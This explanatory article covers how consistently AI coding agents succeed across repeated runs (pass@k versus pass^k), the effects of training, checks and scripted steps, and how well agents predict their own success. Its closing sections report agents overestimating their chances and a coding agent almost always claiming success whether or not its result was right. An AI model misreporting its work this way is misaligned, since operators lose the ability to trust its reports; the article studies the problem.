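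Bjarnason and colleagues measured pass^k on SWE-bench Verified for Qwen3-32B and for DeepSWE, which is Qwen3-32B after reinforcement learning on coding tasks. In the R2E-Gym harness, at the recommended temperatures, the training roughly doubled pass^5 but raised pass@5 by only a fifth. After one success, DeepSWE was more likely than Qwen3-32B to succeed in four more runs, both at the recommended temperatures and at temperature 0. This improvement may not carry over to other harnesses, since in nano-agent, which DeepSWE didn't train with, DeepSWE was slightly less likely than Qwen3-32B to repeat a success at temperature 0.

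Mohsin and colleagues trained Qwen3-Coder first to imitate good runs and then with reinforcement learning. This seems to have mainly widened the range of tasks the model could solve.

| | pass@1 | After selection from 8 | pass@8 | pass@1 divided by pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9% | 33.5% | 46.7% | 68% |
| After imitation | 35.2% | 38.5% | 51.1% | 69% |
| After reinforcement learning | 43.0% | 50.5% | 60.7% | 71% |

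The last column is roughly the model's success rate on issues it solved at least once. This rate hardly changed, so most of the higher score came from solving more issues, not from solving the same ones more reliably. These figures aren't enough to calculate pass^8, which depends on how success rates vary across issues.

The training did make the model better at choosing among its own attempts. During reinforcement learning, software produced deliberately faulty versions of each patch, and the model earned a reward when its tests detected them. After training, selecting attempts with the model's own tests recovered 42 percent of the gap, up from 11 percent.

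### Clearer tasks, checks and fixed procedures

Most operators can't retrain a model, but they can change the system around it. In an undated post about τ-bench, Sierra lists self-correction and longer reasoning among the ways developers are trying to raise pass^k, but gives no effect sizes.

Clearer instructions leave an agent fewer choices that could vary between runs. The finding that ambiguous descriptions make tool arguments less consistent supports this, but it doesn't show how much more often runs would succeed. The cleaned version of τ-bench doesn't show this either, because it drops bad tasks instead of rewriting them. To measure the effect of a clearer description, an operator would need to run the agent several times with both the original description and the clearer one.

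Asking an agent to check its own work may achieve little. Mohsin and colleagues had an agent repeatedly review its patches, and 78 to 85 percent of these reviews changed no code. This procedure solved 36.8 percent of issues, while a single attempt solved 37.8 percent in less than a quarter of the steps. A more structured review did slightly better in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026). A second pass over 500 patches, using written verification procedures, turned eight failures into passes and two passes into failures. The net gain could be due to chance (p = 0.11), and each patch had only one review, so the study doesn't show how consistently the review helps.

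Checks are more useful when they bring in information the agent didn't have, such as the result of running the code. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 80 percent of the time, and a check catches half of its failures, never rejects good work and allows one retry. The success rate rises to 88 percent, and pass^8 rises from 17 to 36 percent. Simple checks can be enough to catch recurring omissions. In ShellBench's restaurant task, for example, a harness could reject any answer that doesn't name its sources.

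For steps that have one right way, such as installing packages or formatting code, an ordinary script can replace the model. In the simple compounding model with 30 steps and a 2 percent error rate per step, replacing ten of the steps with scripts that never fail raises the success rate from 55 to 67 percent. The real gain depends on how often those steps cause failures, which an operator can learn from past trajectories. Making the model's output deterministic doesn't achieve the same thing, because a deterministic agent also repeats its failures.

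### Matching the metric to the use

Jarmak recommends choosing the metric whose failures resemble those of the deployment. The choice can matter a great deal, since pass@5 and pass^5 differ by 27 points for Devstral-2 in nano-agent.

Pass@5 suits an operator who can run five cheap attempts and has tests that reliably identify a correct patch. If the tests are imperfect, pass@5 is only an upper limit on the operator's success rate, and the operator should instead measure how often the selected patch is correct.

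When a person reviews every result, pass@1 is the better guide, because the reviewer spends time on each failed attempt. If a review takes 20 minutes and half of the attempts are good, each accepted patch requires 40 minutes of review on average. Raising pass@5 without raising pass@1 wouldn't reduce that time.

Pass^k suits unattended work where a failure does real damage. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations require a minimum level of consistency before they move an agent from a trial to production, much as aviation systems need certification. Pass^k alone isn't enough for that decision, because it counts a formatting error and a deleted database as equal failures, so Rabanser and colleagues measure the severity of failures separately.

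### Whether consistency should be a separate goal

Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers should optimize for consistency as well as accuracy. If an agent always fails the same tasks, a developer can study those failures and an operator can keep the agent away from them. They can do neither with an equally accurate agent that fails different tasks on each run. Inconsistency can also be unfair, for example if an airline's agent approves a refund for one customer and denies it to another in the same circumstances.

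Rabanser and colleagues argue that better models would make work on consistency redundant only if they never failed, and current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks. An agent with 90 percent accuracy can have a pass^8 anywhere from 43 to 90 percent, depending on how its failures are spread across tasks. At 99 percent accuracy the range narrows to between 92 and 99 percent, but for 100 runs in a row it is still 37 to 99 percent. However, the strongest models in ShellBench were more consistent than their higher scores alone would explain. Work on capability may therefore bring much of the consistency with it, but operators would still have to measure it.

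The other objection is that variation can be useful. A brainstorming tool would be poor if it always gave the same ideas, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better solution. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving out path consistency where it doesn't matter. It is still reasonable to want consistent outcomes, since an agent can take a different route on every run and reach a correct result each time.

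Training is an exception, because varied outcomes are useful there even when the goal is a consistent agent. A common form of reinforcement learning, GRPO, runs a model several times on each task and rewards each attempt relative to the others. Kwok and colleagues note that the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. With a pass-or-fail reward, it also learns nothing when every attempt succeeds. With groups of eight, the share of tasks the model can learn from is therefore pass@8 minus pass^8.

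### Predicting which tasks will vary

The most direct way to find unstable tasks is to run them repeatedly before relying on the agent. This is practical for recurring work, such as weekly dependency updates, because an operator can use past examples with known answers. Five runs are enough to expose the worst cases, since a task that the agent solves half the time has only a 6 percent chance of giving the same outcome in all five. But that chance rises to 59 percent for a task with a 90 percent success rate, so many moderately unreliable tasks will look stable.

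When an operator asks an agent how likely it is to succeed at a new task, the answer tends to be too optimistic. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared agents' estimates with their results on coding tasks and found that every agent overestimated its chances. The true success rates were 35 percent for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27 percent for Opus 4.5 and 22 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In one example, the estimate rose from 72 percent before the agent had written any code to 78 percent midway through.

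Overconfident estimates can still be useful. If an agent succeeds in half of the cases where its estimate is 80 percent, an operator can learn to read 80 as 50. Discrimination matters more. It measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time and always estimates 70 percent is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help anyone decide which results to check. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents for their confidence after each run and found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

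*Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests a reason for the optimism. It tested a coding agent on tasks in business software, and the agent almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right. Mistakes in the code, such as a wrong field name, produced error messages that the agent could act on, but mistakes about the business did not. In one run, the agent invented a rule that damaged circuit boards belong in the fridge, and the resulting program ran without errors.
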